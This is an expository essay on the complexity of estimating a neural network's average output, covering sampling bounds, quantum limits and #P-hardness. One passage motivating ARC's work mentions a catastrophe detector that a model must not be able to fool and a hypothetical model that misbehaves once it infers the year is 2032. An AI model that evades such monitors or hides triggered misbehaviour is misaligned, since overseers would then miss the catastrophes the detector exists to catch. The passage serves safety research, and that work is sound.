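# Can a neural network's average output be estimated faster than by sampling? What complexity theory says

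## What is being estimated, and what does sampling cost?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network turns each input into an output through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its expected output is the average of its outputs over a specified distribution of inputs. Many quantities that engineers care about have this form, including a model's average loss and how often it makes a particular mistake.

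The standard way to estimate a network's expected output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on independent random inputs and averages the results. Sampling uses the weights only to run the network, whereas a weight-based estimator may analyse them in any way. The open question is whether such an estimator can match sampling's accuracy with less computation. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, have worked on closely related questions since the 1970s. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, now studies the question for neural networks.

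The quantity being estimated is a network's expected output, μ = E[M(X)], where M is the network with its weights fixed and X is a random input. A typical example is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights and Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. The estimator receives one particular set of weights, and μ is an average over inputs only.

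A simpler case matters more for the theory. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the output is always 0 or 1. Then μ is the fraction of the 2^n inputs on which the network outputs 1, called the acceptance probability and written p below. A network with real-valued outputs can be made to output only 0 or 1 by adding a threshold after its last layer. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a step that outputs 1 when its argument exceeds 3, which turned the expected output into the probability of an unusually large value. Trying every input would give p exactly, but for n = 100 that takes about 10^30 runs.

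### The cost of sampling

Let σ² be the variance of the output on one random input. Sampling draws X₁, …, X_N independently and returns the average of M(X₁), …, M(X_N). The average is correct in expectation, so its mean squared error equals its variance. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², which gives

mean squared error = Nσ²/N² = σ²/N.

The typical error is therefore σ/√N. Reducing the error to ε standard deviations takes N = 1/ε² samples, so the total time is 1/ε² times the time of one run. N does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a network with a thousand input bits needs no more samples than a network with ten, though each run may take longer. High accuracy is slow to reach, however, because each further decimal digit multiplies the total time by 100.

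Mean squared error describes typical behaviour. A bound named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the chance of an atypical result, for outputs between 0 and 1. Its main ingredient is a lemma: if Y lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ, then E[exp(s(Y − μ))] ≤ exp(s²/8) for every s. Multiply N independent copies of this inequality together and apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t. The result is

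Pr(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−sNε + Ns²/8).

The choice s = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest, at exp(−2Nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

Pr(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

To keep the failure probability below δ, it is enough to take N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For a 0/1-valued network with p close to one half, σ is about 0.5, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.5/100 = 0.005, and the estimate lands within 0.01 of the truth about 95% of the time. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also gives about 10,000 as the number of samples needed to tell an average output of 0.49 from one of 0.50. Hoeffding's bound requires about 18,400 runs to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, because it has to cover every distribution on the interval. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million takes about four times as many runs,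 72,500, which is roughly the number needed to halve the error at 95%.

The experiments of Wu and colleagues include an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 units, which has five weight matrices of 65,536 entries each. One run takes about 650,000 multiplications and additions, and 10,000 runs take about 6.6 billion. A weight-based estimator has to reach the same accuracy as those runs with fewer operations.

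### Three measures of error

"The same accuracy" can refer to additive, relative or variance-normalised error. Additive error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth, and relative error is that difference as a fraction of the truth. Variance-normalised error is the squared error divided by σ². For sampling with N samples, it averages 1/N for any network, so an estimator with a variance-normalised error of 1/5,000 is about as accurate as sampling with 5,000 samples.

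The three measures give similar results when the acceptance probability p is near one half, but different results when the event is rare. The variance of a 0/1 output is p(1 − p), so the typical relative error of sampling is √((1 − p)/(pN)), and keeping it at ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. The table compares 10,000 samples with an estimator that returns zero for every network. Additive and relative errors are root-mean-square values.

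| Event and method | Additive error | Relative error | Variance-normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, sampling | 0.005 | 1% | 1/10,000 |
| p = 1/2, answer zero | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| p = 1/1,000,000, sampling | 0.00001 | 1,000% | 1/10,000 |
| p = 1/1,000,000, answer zero | 0.000001 | 100% | about 1/1,000,000 |

In the last two rows, the constant answer does best on every measure. Its squared error is p², which is smaller than sampling's p(1 − p)/N whenever N is below (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p. When p is one in a million, 10,000 runs miss the event entirely 99% of the time, and the estimate is zero. In the remaining 1%, a single hit raises the estimate to 1/10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

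For events rarer than 1/N, an algorithm can have lower squared error than N samples without using any information about the network. A useful estimate of a rare event's probability therefore needs a bound on relative error, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Why rare events matter

ARC's interest in the problem comes from exactly this regime. *Competing with sampling* describes a simple scheme for making an AI model safe. A second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each output of the model as catastrophic (1) or not (0). Developers then search for input distributions on which catastrophes are as likely as possible, and train the model to make them as unlikely as possible. Both steps need the expected output of the combined system, model plus detector. If catastrophes are rare, sampling is far too slow to supply it. (The scheme also needs a detector that the model cannot fool,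 which is a separate problem.)

Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation* that a developer who can run a model a billion times has a reasonable chance of never seeing an event with a probability below one in a billion. Such an event may still matter, because its probability can rise sharply when the inputs in use differ from the inputs in testing. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that ordinary training has the same problem, since it also relies on samples, which may never include the dangerous event.

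Knowing a network's structure could in principle make estimation much faster. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and the conditions are independent, each with probability one in a million. The product rule gives 10^(−18) for the catastrophe. ARC says this estimate takes about 3 million samples, a million per condition, against 10^18 for direct sampling. The 3 million is a little optimistic, because a million runs yield only one hit on average for each condition, and about three times in four at least one condition would get no hits, making the estimated product zero. Ten million runs per condition would usually bring the answer within a factor of about two. That is still far fewer runs than direct sampling needs, but the method depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent, which no feasible number of runs of the whole system would reveal.

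### Kinds of method and kinds of guarantee

A black-box method can run the network on inputs of its choice but cannot read the weights. Monte Carlo sampling is the simplest example, and more sophisticated methods choose their inputs deliberately. Weight-based estimators include all black-box methods, since anyone who has the weights can run the network.

If the input X is a standard Gaussian vector, the expected output of a single ReLU unit can be computed exactly from its weights, without sampling. The unit outputs max(w·X, 0), where w is the list of its weights. Since w·X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w, a short integral gives an expected output of ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖w‖. Computing ‖w‖ takes about as long as running the unit once. The formula no longer applies at the second layer, because its inputs are the outputs of the first layer, which are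 not Gaussian and which depend on one another because they share the same X.

ARC wants a specific kind of weight-based estimator, which it informally calls a mechanistic estimator. This kind computes its answer by deduction from the network's structure, without ever assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that mechanistic estimators can always match the performance of sampling if they also receive a suitable short description of the structure.

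Sampling has a worst-case guarantee. Its mean squared error is σ²/N for every network, even one an adversary designed to be difficult, and the only randomness is in the choice of inputs. The theorems of Wu and colleagues give average-case guarantees, which hold on average over a stated distribution of networks. These theorems bound the squared error averaged over random weights, so the error can still be large on a small share of networks. (By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of them can have a squared error over 100 times the average.) Trained networks may well fall in that share, because training selects weights that a random draw would almost never produce. An average-case success therefore does not contradict a worst-case barrier, and neither shows whether a trained network's average can be estimated faster than by sampling.

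### Four complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, which here is the description of the network.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given network outputs 1 on a given input, which only requires running the network.

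NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a network outputs 1 on at least one input. Any such input is a proof, which can be checked by running the network on it once.

BPP contains the problems that an algorithm using random bits can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Sampling is one such algorithm, and it can quickly distinguish a network that accepts at least two thirds of its inputs from one that accepts at most a third.

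#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems: how many solutions does an NP problem have? For a 0/1-valued network the count of accepted inputs is 2^n times the acceptance probability, so computing p exactly is a #P problem. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count also reveals whether it is zero. Even so, nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for #P, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

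### Impossible, unknown and unproved

Calling an estimation problem "hard" may mean that no algorithm can solve it quickly, that nobody knows an algorithm that does, or that most experts believe no such algorithm exists but cannot prove it. Recent events have shown how much these claims differ.

Many hardness results rested on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of constraints, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to polynomial factors, and also counts the satisfying assignments. It can therefore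 compute exact acceptance probabilities for such formulas faster than most theorists had thought possible. Two other standard hardness assumptions were also refuted that month. Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog, had written two years earlier that the evidence for all three was that many people had tried and failed to disprove them. He published that text in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after the refutations.

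The refutation does not make estimation on neural networks easy, because rewriting a general circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds roughly one variable per gate, which cancels the speedup when the circuit has many more gates than inputs. The algorithm is also impractical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

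Most proofs of impossibility apply only to restricted kinds of computation. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that circuits built only from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum computed from a matrix's entries that is as hard to compute as any problem in #P. Fortnow explains in a post on the result that it does not carry over to ordinary computers, and that P versus NP remains far from being resolved. Theorists therefore state most limits on general algorithms in the form "if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm for this problem exists."

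Black-box methods are also a restricted kind of computation, and the restriction makes unconditional proofs possible. Such a method learns about the network only by running it, so a theorist can bound how much N runs reveal without any assumption about computing time. A weight-based estimator has all the information about the network from the start, so it is limited only by the time needed to process that information, and lower bounds on time are the hardest results to prove in complexity theory.

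## Can any method that only runs the network beat sampling?

On an ordinary computer, no method that only runs the network can beat Monte Carlo sampling by more than a constant factor on every network. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proved that estimating an average to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, requires at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² runs. By Hoeffding's bound, sampling needs at most ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. The lower bound holds even for methods that choose each input based on earlier outputs and do unlimited computation between runs.

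### Telling 0.49 from 0.51

The proof reduces guessing which way a coin is biased to estimating a network's average output. The truth table of a 0/1-valued network lists its outputs on all 2^n inputs. In the proof, the table's average is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the ones are in random positions. An estimator with error below ε must return more than 1/2 in the first case and less than 1/2 in the second, so its answer shows which average the table has.

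Because the positions are random, every untried input has the same chance of giving a 1, so choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help. If N is far below 2^(n/2), the answers behave like N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The best guess is that the coin is biased towards the side that came up more often, which is wrong when a coin biased towards heads happens to give more tails, or vice versa.

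A particular sequence with k more tails than heads has probability

2^(−N) · (1 − 4ε²)^(N/2) · ((1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε))^(k/2).

About 48% of all 2^N sequences have between 0 and 2√N more tails than heads. Adding up their probabilities gives, for small ε,

failure probability ≥ about 0.48 · exp(−2ε²N − 4ε√N).

When δ is very small, the first term in the exponent dominates, and N has to be close to ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), the same value Hoeffding's bound gives. Canetti and colleagues state a constant half as large. They also prove a bound of the same order on the average number of runs for methods that decide when to stop as they go.

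For ε = 0.01, a method with a fixed number of runs can improve only a little on sampling. By the normal approximation to coin tossing, any such method needs at least 6,800 runs to keep its failure probability at 5%, while sampling needs about 9,600. At a failure probability of one in a million, the figures are 56,500 and 59,800.

The argument has one gap, because no network of moderate size can compute a random table. Knowing only that the network is small can therefore help in principle. If the network's description takes s bits, an algorithm can run it on N = (s ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε random inputs and then search all 2^s descriptions for one that matches every answer. A description that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of inputs matches with probability at most e^(−εN), so with probability 1 − δ every matching description has an average within ε of the network's. This takes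 roughly s/ε runs, which is fewer than 1/ε² once ε is well below 1/s.

But the search is infeasible. The 256-unit MLP in Wu and colleagues' experiments has 327,680 weights, so at 16 bits per weight the number of candidates has more than a million digits. Cryptographers also believe that some small circuits have outputs that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random table. If they are right, the lower bound holds on those circuits for every fast black-box method.

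### Methods without randomness

A deterministic black-box method does far worse than sampling. Suppose it tries q of the 2^n inputs and every answer is 0. The network may output 0 everywhere, or it may output 1 on every input that the method did not try. The true average could then be 0 or 1 − q/2^n, and the method must give the same estimate in both cases. Its best choice is the midpoint, which leaves an error of

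(1 − q/2^n)/2.

A method therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)2^n runs to guarantee an error of at most ε. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 98% of all inputs, or about 1.2 × 10^30 runs. This bound can't be improved, because a method can achieve that error by running the network on (1 − 2ε)2^n inputs and counting the output on each remaining input as 1/2.

A small amount of randomness removes the problem. Goldreich, in *A Sample of Samplers*, describes a method that treats the inputs as elements of a finite field, picks two elements r and s at random, and runs the network on r + a₁s, r + a₂s and so on, where a₁, a₂, … are fixed and distinct. Any two of these inputs are independent of each other. That is enough for the variances to add, so the mean squared error is still σ²/N. For n = 100 and 10,000 runs, the method uses 200 random bits, where independent sampling uses a million. It saves no runs,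 and it is less reliable than independent sampling when δ has to be very small. (Other samplers in the survey repair that defect.)

The number of random bits cannot fall much further. Canetti and colleagues prove in the same paper that a method making 10,000 runs needs at least about 89 bits when ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%. With fewer bits, the method's possible random choices would cover too few different inputs, and a table could hold ones on many of those inputs and zeros almost everywhere else.

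### When to stop for a rare event

For relative error, no number of runs fixed in advance is enough for every network, because the acceptance probability p may be arbitrarily close to zero. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, analyse a simple rule that avoids this problem. The rule is to keep sampling until the outputs add up to a chosen total r, and then to return r divided by the number of runs. To keep the relative error below ε with failure probability δ, it is enough to take

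r = ln(2/δ)/(ln(1 + ε) − ε/(1 + ε)).

For a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, r is 839. The rule adjusts the number of runs to p without requiring p in advance. A 0/1-valued network reaches 839 acceptances after about 1,700 runs if p = 1/2, but after about 839 million runs if p is one in a million.

When ε and δ are small, the average number of samples is close to 2 ln(1/δ)/(pε²). Gajek and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method based on independent samples can use fewer, up to a factor that approaches 1. In 1995, Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross showed that a related method is within a constant factor of the best possible for every distribution of outputs between 0 and 1.

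Choosing the inputs deliberately does not help here either. To tell a network that never outputs 1 from one that outputs 1 on a fraction p of inputs, a method has to find one of those inputs. If they are placed at random, that takes on the order of 1/p runs.

### What outside knowledge can save

Practitioners beat plain sampling, often by large factors, when they know something about the function. One technique is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours those that contribute most to the average. To correct for the change, it multiplies the output on each input x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the new one. This keeps the average correct as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every input that contributes to it.

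Suppose a network outputs 1 only when its first 17 input bits are all 1, and then for only one eighth of the combinations of the remaining bits. Its acceptance probability is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Plain sampling takes about 100 million runs to reach a typical relative error of 10%. Someone who knows about the 17 bits can set them to 1, sample the rest, and multiply the result by 2^(−17), which takes 700 runs for the same error. But if the network also outputs 1 on inputs where those bits are not all 1, this procedure never samples them, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error.

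A control variate is a function g that resembles the network and has a known average. The method uses sampling to estimate the average difference between the network and g, then adds g's known average. If g is suitably scaled and its correlation with the network is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.99 reduces the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 50, while a g uncorrelated with the network gives no reduction.

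Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones and relies on the function being smooth. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most L, the average of its values at the midpoints of N equal pieces is within L/(4N) of the true average, while sampling's error falls only as 1/√N. In d dimensions, the standard guarantee for smooth functions is an error of order (log N)^d/N, which is useless for a network with hundreds of inputs unless only a few of them, or a few combinations, matter. Arbitrary functions of bit strings have no smoothness, so the deterministic bound applies to them in full. How much quasi-Monte Carlo helps on actual networks has to be measured by experiment.

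### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can reduce the number of runs from 1/ε² to about 1/ε without knowing anything about the network. It runs the network on a superposition, a state that combines all inputs and gives each a number called an amplitude. The chance of observing an input is its squared amplitude. All amplitudes are equal at the start, so if the network accepts a fraction p of the inputs, their combined amplitude is √p, which can be written as sin θ.

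Lov Grover's operation flips the sign of the accepted inputs' amplitudes and then reflects every amplitude about the mean. This rotates the state, and after k repetitions the accepted inputs together have amplitude sin((2k + 1)θ), where p = sin²θ. Amplitude estimation, an algorithm by Brassard, Høyer, Mosca and Tapp, estimates θ by measuring how fast the state rotates. The angle builds up over N steps, so the error in θ is of order 1/N. The error in p is then of order σ/N, where σ = √(p(1 − p)), compared with σ/√N for sampling. For p near one half, amplitude estimation takes about 320 steps to give an error below 0.01 with probability at least 81%, while sampling takes about 4,300 runs to reach the same accuracy with the same probability.

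No quantum algorithm can do better than on the order of 1/ε runs. Beals, Buhrman, Cleve, Mosca and de Wolf proved in 1998 that after T runs, an algorithm's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the entries of the truth table. If the table is filled at random, with each entry equal to 1 with probability p, the probability of "yes" becomes a polynomial in p that stays between 0 and 1. To decide whether p is above one half with error probability at most δ, the algorithm needs this polynomial to rise from at most δ at p = 1/2 − ε to at least 1 − δ at p = 1/2 + ε. By Bernstein's inequality for polynomials, a rise that steep requires a degree of at least about (1 − 2δ)/(2ε), so T is at least about (1 − 2δ)/(4ε). Papageorgiou (2003), in *Average case quantum lower bounds for computing the boolean mean*, proved related bounds that hold on average over tables.

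### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

Quantum computers can answer some other questions about a table with exponentially fewer runs than ordinary computers need. For example, Peter Shor's factoring algorithm relies on finding the period of a table whose entries repeat. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that for yes-or-no questions, a reduction this large is possible only for a rare kind of table.

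Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved them right. Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The theorem implies that an ordinary deterministic algorithm can estimate the "yes" probability of any T-run quantum algorithm to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of tables, with at most

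(4T)^8/(ε^14 δ^8)

runs.

The simulation starts from the polynomial of Beals and colleagues. The influence of a table entry is the average squared change in the polynomial when that entry flips. Turturean proved that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance v has an entry with influence at least (v/d)^7. The classical algorithm looks up that entry, substitutes its value, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. The influences add up to at most 2T, and each lookup reduces the expected total by the influence of the entry it reads, so the process cannot go on for long. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Here x₄ has influence 0.25 and every other entry has influence at most 0.02, so the algorithm would read x₄ first.

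The bound is polynomial but enormous. For T = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 7 × 10^42 runs, more than the number of entries in the table of a network with 100 input bits. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) reduces the growth to T^6/(εδ)², up to a constant, for a closely related statement. In that statement, the yes-or-no question has to make sense on a fraction δ of all tables, and the classical algorithm may be wrong on a fraction ε of those.

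The theorem extends the limit on quantum speedups from averages to every yes-or-no question, though the limit is only polynomial and holds only on most tables. It adds little for averages, where the largest possible quantum speedup was already known to be quadratic. On a uniformly random table, answering 1/2 without running the network is also almost always nearly exact. The table of a designed or trained network is far from typical, so larger quantum speedups remain possible on particular networks.

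The result does not affect Shor's algorithm, whose table is periodic (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The corresponding statement for search problems is false, because Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem on random tables with an exponential quantum saving (Blanc, Docter and colleagues 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*). The theorem also limits only how many times an algorithm reads the table, not its total computing time (Swayne 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

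On ordinary computers, a method can therefore beat sampling by more than a constant factor only if it knows the network's structure or reads its weights. Wu and colleagues' estimator computes its answer from the weights without running the network on any inputs.

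## How hard is it to compute a network's expected output exactly?

A method that reads the weights could in principle calculate the expected output exactly. A short formula does this for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and Gaussian inputs. For deeper networks, exact calculation is in general at least as hard as every counting problem in #P, because ReLU networks can reproduce any Boolean circuit (an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits).

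### From circuits to networks

If x and y are bits, then

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The AND unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The OR formula follows from the other two, since x OR y is false only when NOT x and NOT y are both true. A NOT gate doesn't need a separate unit, because the next layer's weights and biases (the constants added to each weighted sum) can include it. A chain of units can carry a value across several layers to a later gate, since ReLU leaves a bit unchanged.

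The resulting network agrees with the circuit on all 2^n bit strings. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, its expected output is therefore the circuit's acceptance probability, and computing it exactly means counting the accepted inputs. An estimate with additive error below 2^(−n−1) is enough, because rounding it to the nearest multiple of 2^(−n) recovers the count. For n = 100, sampling would need about 2^200 runs to reach that accuracy, while trying every input takes 2^100 runs.

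For 3-SAT formulas, two hidden layers are enough. The constraint "x OR y OR NOT z" fails only when all three parts are 0, and ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Let U be the sum of such units, one for each constraint, so that U counts the violated constraints. Then ReLU(1 − U) is 1 if the formula holds and 0 if not. The formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z), for example, becomes

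ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x − z)).

Its expected output is 1/2, because four of the eight inputs satisfy it.

### What #P-hardness means

A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, the class of counting problems that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. Counting the inputs a circuit accepts is #P-hard because, for solutions of a given length, the fast check that defines an NP problem can be written as a circuit that accepts exactly the valid solutions. Rewriting the circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate, but the gate's inputs determine that variable's value, so the formula has as many satisfying assignments as the circuit has accepted inputs. Computing the expected output exactly is therefore #P-hard even for networks with two hidden layers.

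Seinosuke Toda later proved that one exact count, the answer to a single #P problem, is enough to answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" any fixed number of times. One example is whether there is a smaller network that gives the same output as a given network for every input. Even someone who had found the smaller network would have no obvious quick way to prove that the two always agree.

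Toda's proof first replaces "there is a solution" with "the number of solutions is odd". If a formula has solutions, adding the right number of random constraints, each fixing whether a sum of some variables is odd or even, leaves exactly one solution with probability at least about 1/8. A formula without solutions still has none. Repeating this at each level of the hierarchy reduces the problem to finding how many random strings r give an odd count f(r). The polynomial 3f⁴ + 4f³ turns even counts into multiples of 4, and odd counts into numbers one below a multiple of 4. Applying it again does the same for 16, then 256, and so on. Once this modulus exceeds the number of random strings, the sum of the results over all r determines how many counts are odd, because it equals minus that number plus a multiple of the modulus. This sum is the answer to a single #P problem.

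None of this depends on the exponential time hypothesis, because the algorithms that refuted it still take more than polynomial time to count solutions. One of those algorithms is OpenAI's. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second, which an internal Claude model found without human input.

Proving that no fast exact method exists would take a breakthrough. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even if P equals NP, exact counting might still be hard, because nobody has shown that fast algorithms for NP would give fast algorithms for #P.

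### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and a linear output computes Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ lists the weights into unit i and vᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output. By the formula for a single unit, ReLU(wᵢ·X) averages ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π) when X is a standard Gaussian vector. Averages add even when the units depend on one another, so

expected output = Σ vᵢ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π).

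With 256 inputs and 256 hidden units, this takes about 66,000 multiplications, the same as one run of the network. Sampling takes 10,000 times as many multiplications to reach a typical error of 1% of a standard deviation. Biases add little difficulty. If a unit has bias b and its weights have length s, its average output is bΦ(b/s) + sφ(b/s), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. Standard routines compute Φ and φ quickly to any accuracy.

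Random bits make the same architecture hard. In the subset-sum problem, the input is a list of positive integers w₁, …, wₙ and a target t, and the counting version asks how many subsets add up to t. If xᵢ is 1 when the subset includes wᵢ and 0 when it does not, the subset's sum is S = w·x. The expression

ReLU(S − t + 1) − 2 ReLU(S − t) + ReLU(S − t − 1)

is 1 when S = t and 0 for every other integer S. Three hidden units with biases therefore compute it, and its average is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. Counting subset sums is #P-hard. Because averages add, someone who could compute the exact average of a single ReLU unit could find this count with three such computations, so even one unit is #P-hard.

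One method is still faster than trying all 2^n inputs. It splits the inputs into two halves and lists the 2^(n/2) possible partial sums of each half, then sorts the second list and stores running totals. For each sum in the first list, a quick search finds the sums in the second that make the unit positive, and the running totals give their contribution. For n = 100, this takes about 10^15 steps times a modest factor, compared with about 10^30 runs to try every input. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis doesn't improve on this for subset sum, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

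The hardness of a single layer also depends on its weights having many digits. If the weights are 16-bit integers and n = 100, an algorithm can process the inputs one at a time, keeping a table of how many combinations give each possible sum. Filling the table takes fewer than a billion additions per unit. Restricting the weights to small integers doesn't make the two-layer networks built from 3-SAT formulas easier, because their weights are already only 1 and −1.

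### Deeper ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs

Wu and colleagues describe a network's exact expected loss as typically intractable. They study networks without biases on Gaussian inputs. The 3-SAT construction can be adapted to this setting, but it needs random bits and a constant to use as a bias.

One Gaussian input, g, replaces the constant. Two units compute |g| = ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g), and |g| then takes the place of 1 throughout the network. The construction converts every other input xᵢ to

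min(k·ReLU(xᵢ), |g|),

where k is a very large weight. This is 0 when xᵢ is negative and |g| when xᵢ is positive, except in a narrow range just above zero. ReLU units can compute the minimum, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Two hidden layers produce these substitute bits and two more evaluate the formula. The output is |g| if the formula holds and 0 if not.

Since g is independent of the other inputs, the expected output is √(2/π)·p, where p is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. The narrow range adds an error of at most about 0.4n/k. With k = n·2^(n+1), the error is small enough that rounding gives the exact number of satisfying assignments. Computing the expected output to slightly more than n binary digits is therefore #P-hard for ReLU networks with four hidden layers and no biases. Wu and colleagues' main experiment uses networks of the same depth, but their weights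 are random, while the reduction needs carefully chosen weights.

### Is the network ever positive?

A seemingly easier question is whether a ReLU network outputs a positive number on any input at all. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that questions of this kind are NP-complete, meaning they are in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Their paper introduced Reluplex, a program for verifying properties of ReLU networks, which they applied to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. A "yes" answer has a short proof, a list of the active units (those with a positive weighted sum). Given this list, the network is linear, and linear programming can find an input with a positive output if there is one.

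One hidden layer is enough for hardness. Take a 3-SAT formula with m constraints and let U be the sum of violation units from before, now with real numbers as inputs. Define

f(x) = 1 − U(x) − m·Σ dist(xᵢ),

where dist(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Four ReLU units compute each distance:

dist(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

If some assignment satisfies the formula, f equals 1 at that assignment. If none does, U is at least 1 at every bit string. Moving away from the nearest bit string reduces U by at most m times the total distance moved, and the last term of f subtracts m times that distance, so f is never positive.

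Adding a final ReLU to f gives a network whose expected output over Gaussian inputs is zero exactly when f is never positive. Since f is continuous, if it is positive at one point, it is also positive on a small region around that point. Even deciding whether an expected output is zero is therefore NP-hard, because it would settle whether f is ever positive.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella later sharpened the result by proving that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a ReLU network's maximum to within a constant factor. In 2025 Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla studied networks with one hidden layer and few inputs. An algorithm can decide positivity for these networks by going through every region where the network is linear, in time that grows roughly as the number of units raised to the number of inputs. They gave evidence that the number of inputs must appear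 in the exponent, using a reduction from problems that theorists believe have this property. They also argued from the exponential time hypothesis that going through the regions is essentially optimal. That argument no longer works, though its conclusion may still be true.

### Polynomial activations and perfect matchings

Some networks replace ReLU with a polynomial such as z². If the activation has degree d and the network has L hidden layers, the output is a polynomial of degree d^L in the inputs. To compute the expected output exactly, we can expand this polynomial and average each term. For a standard Gaussian input, every odd power averages to zero, and the second, fourth and sixth powers average to 1, 3 and 15. With n inputs, the expansion has on the order of n^(d^L) terms, which is polynomial in n when d and L are fixed.

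The exponent is usually too large for this to be practical. Four layers of squaring with 256 inputs give a polynomial of degree 16, which can have about 2.6 × 10^25 terms. Sometimes the polynomial's structure allows a faster calculation. With two squaring layers, a unit in the second layer squares an expression xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the weights. The average of that square is (tr A)² + 2 tr(A²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For 256 inputs, this formula takes about 17 million multiplications, while the full expansion has about 183 million terms.

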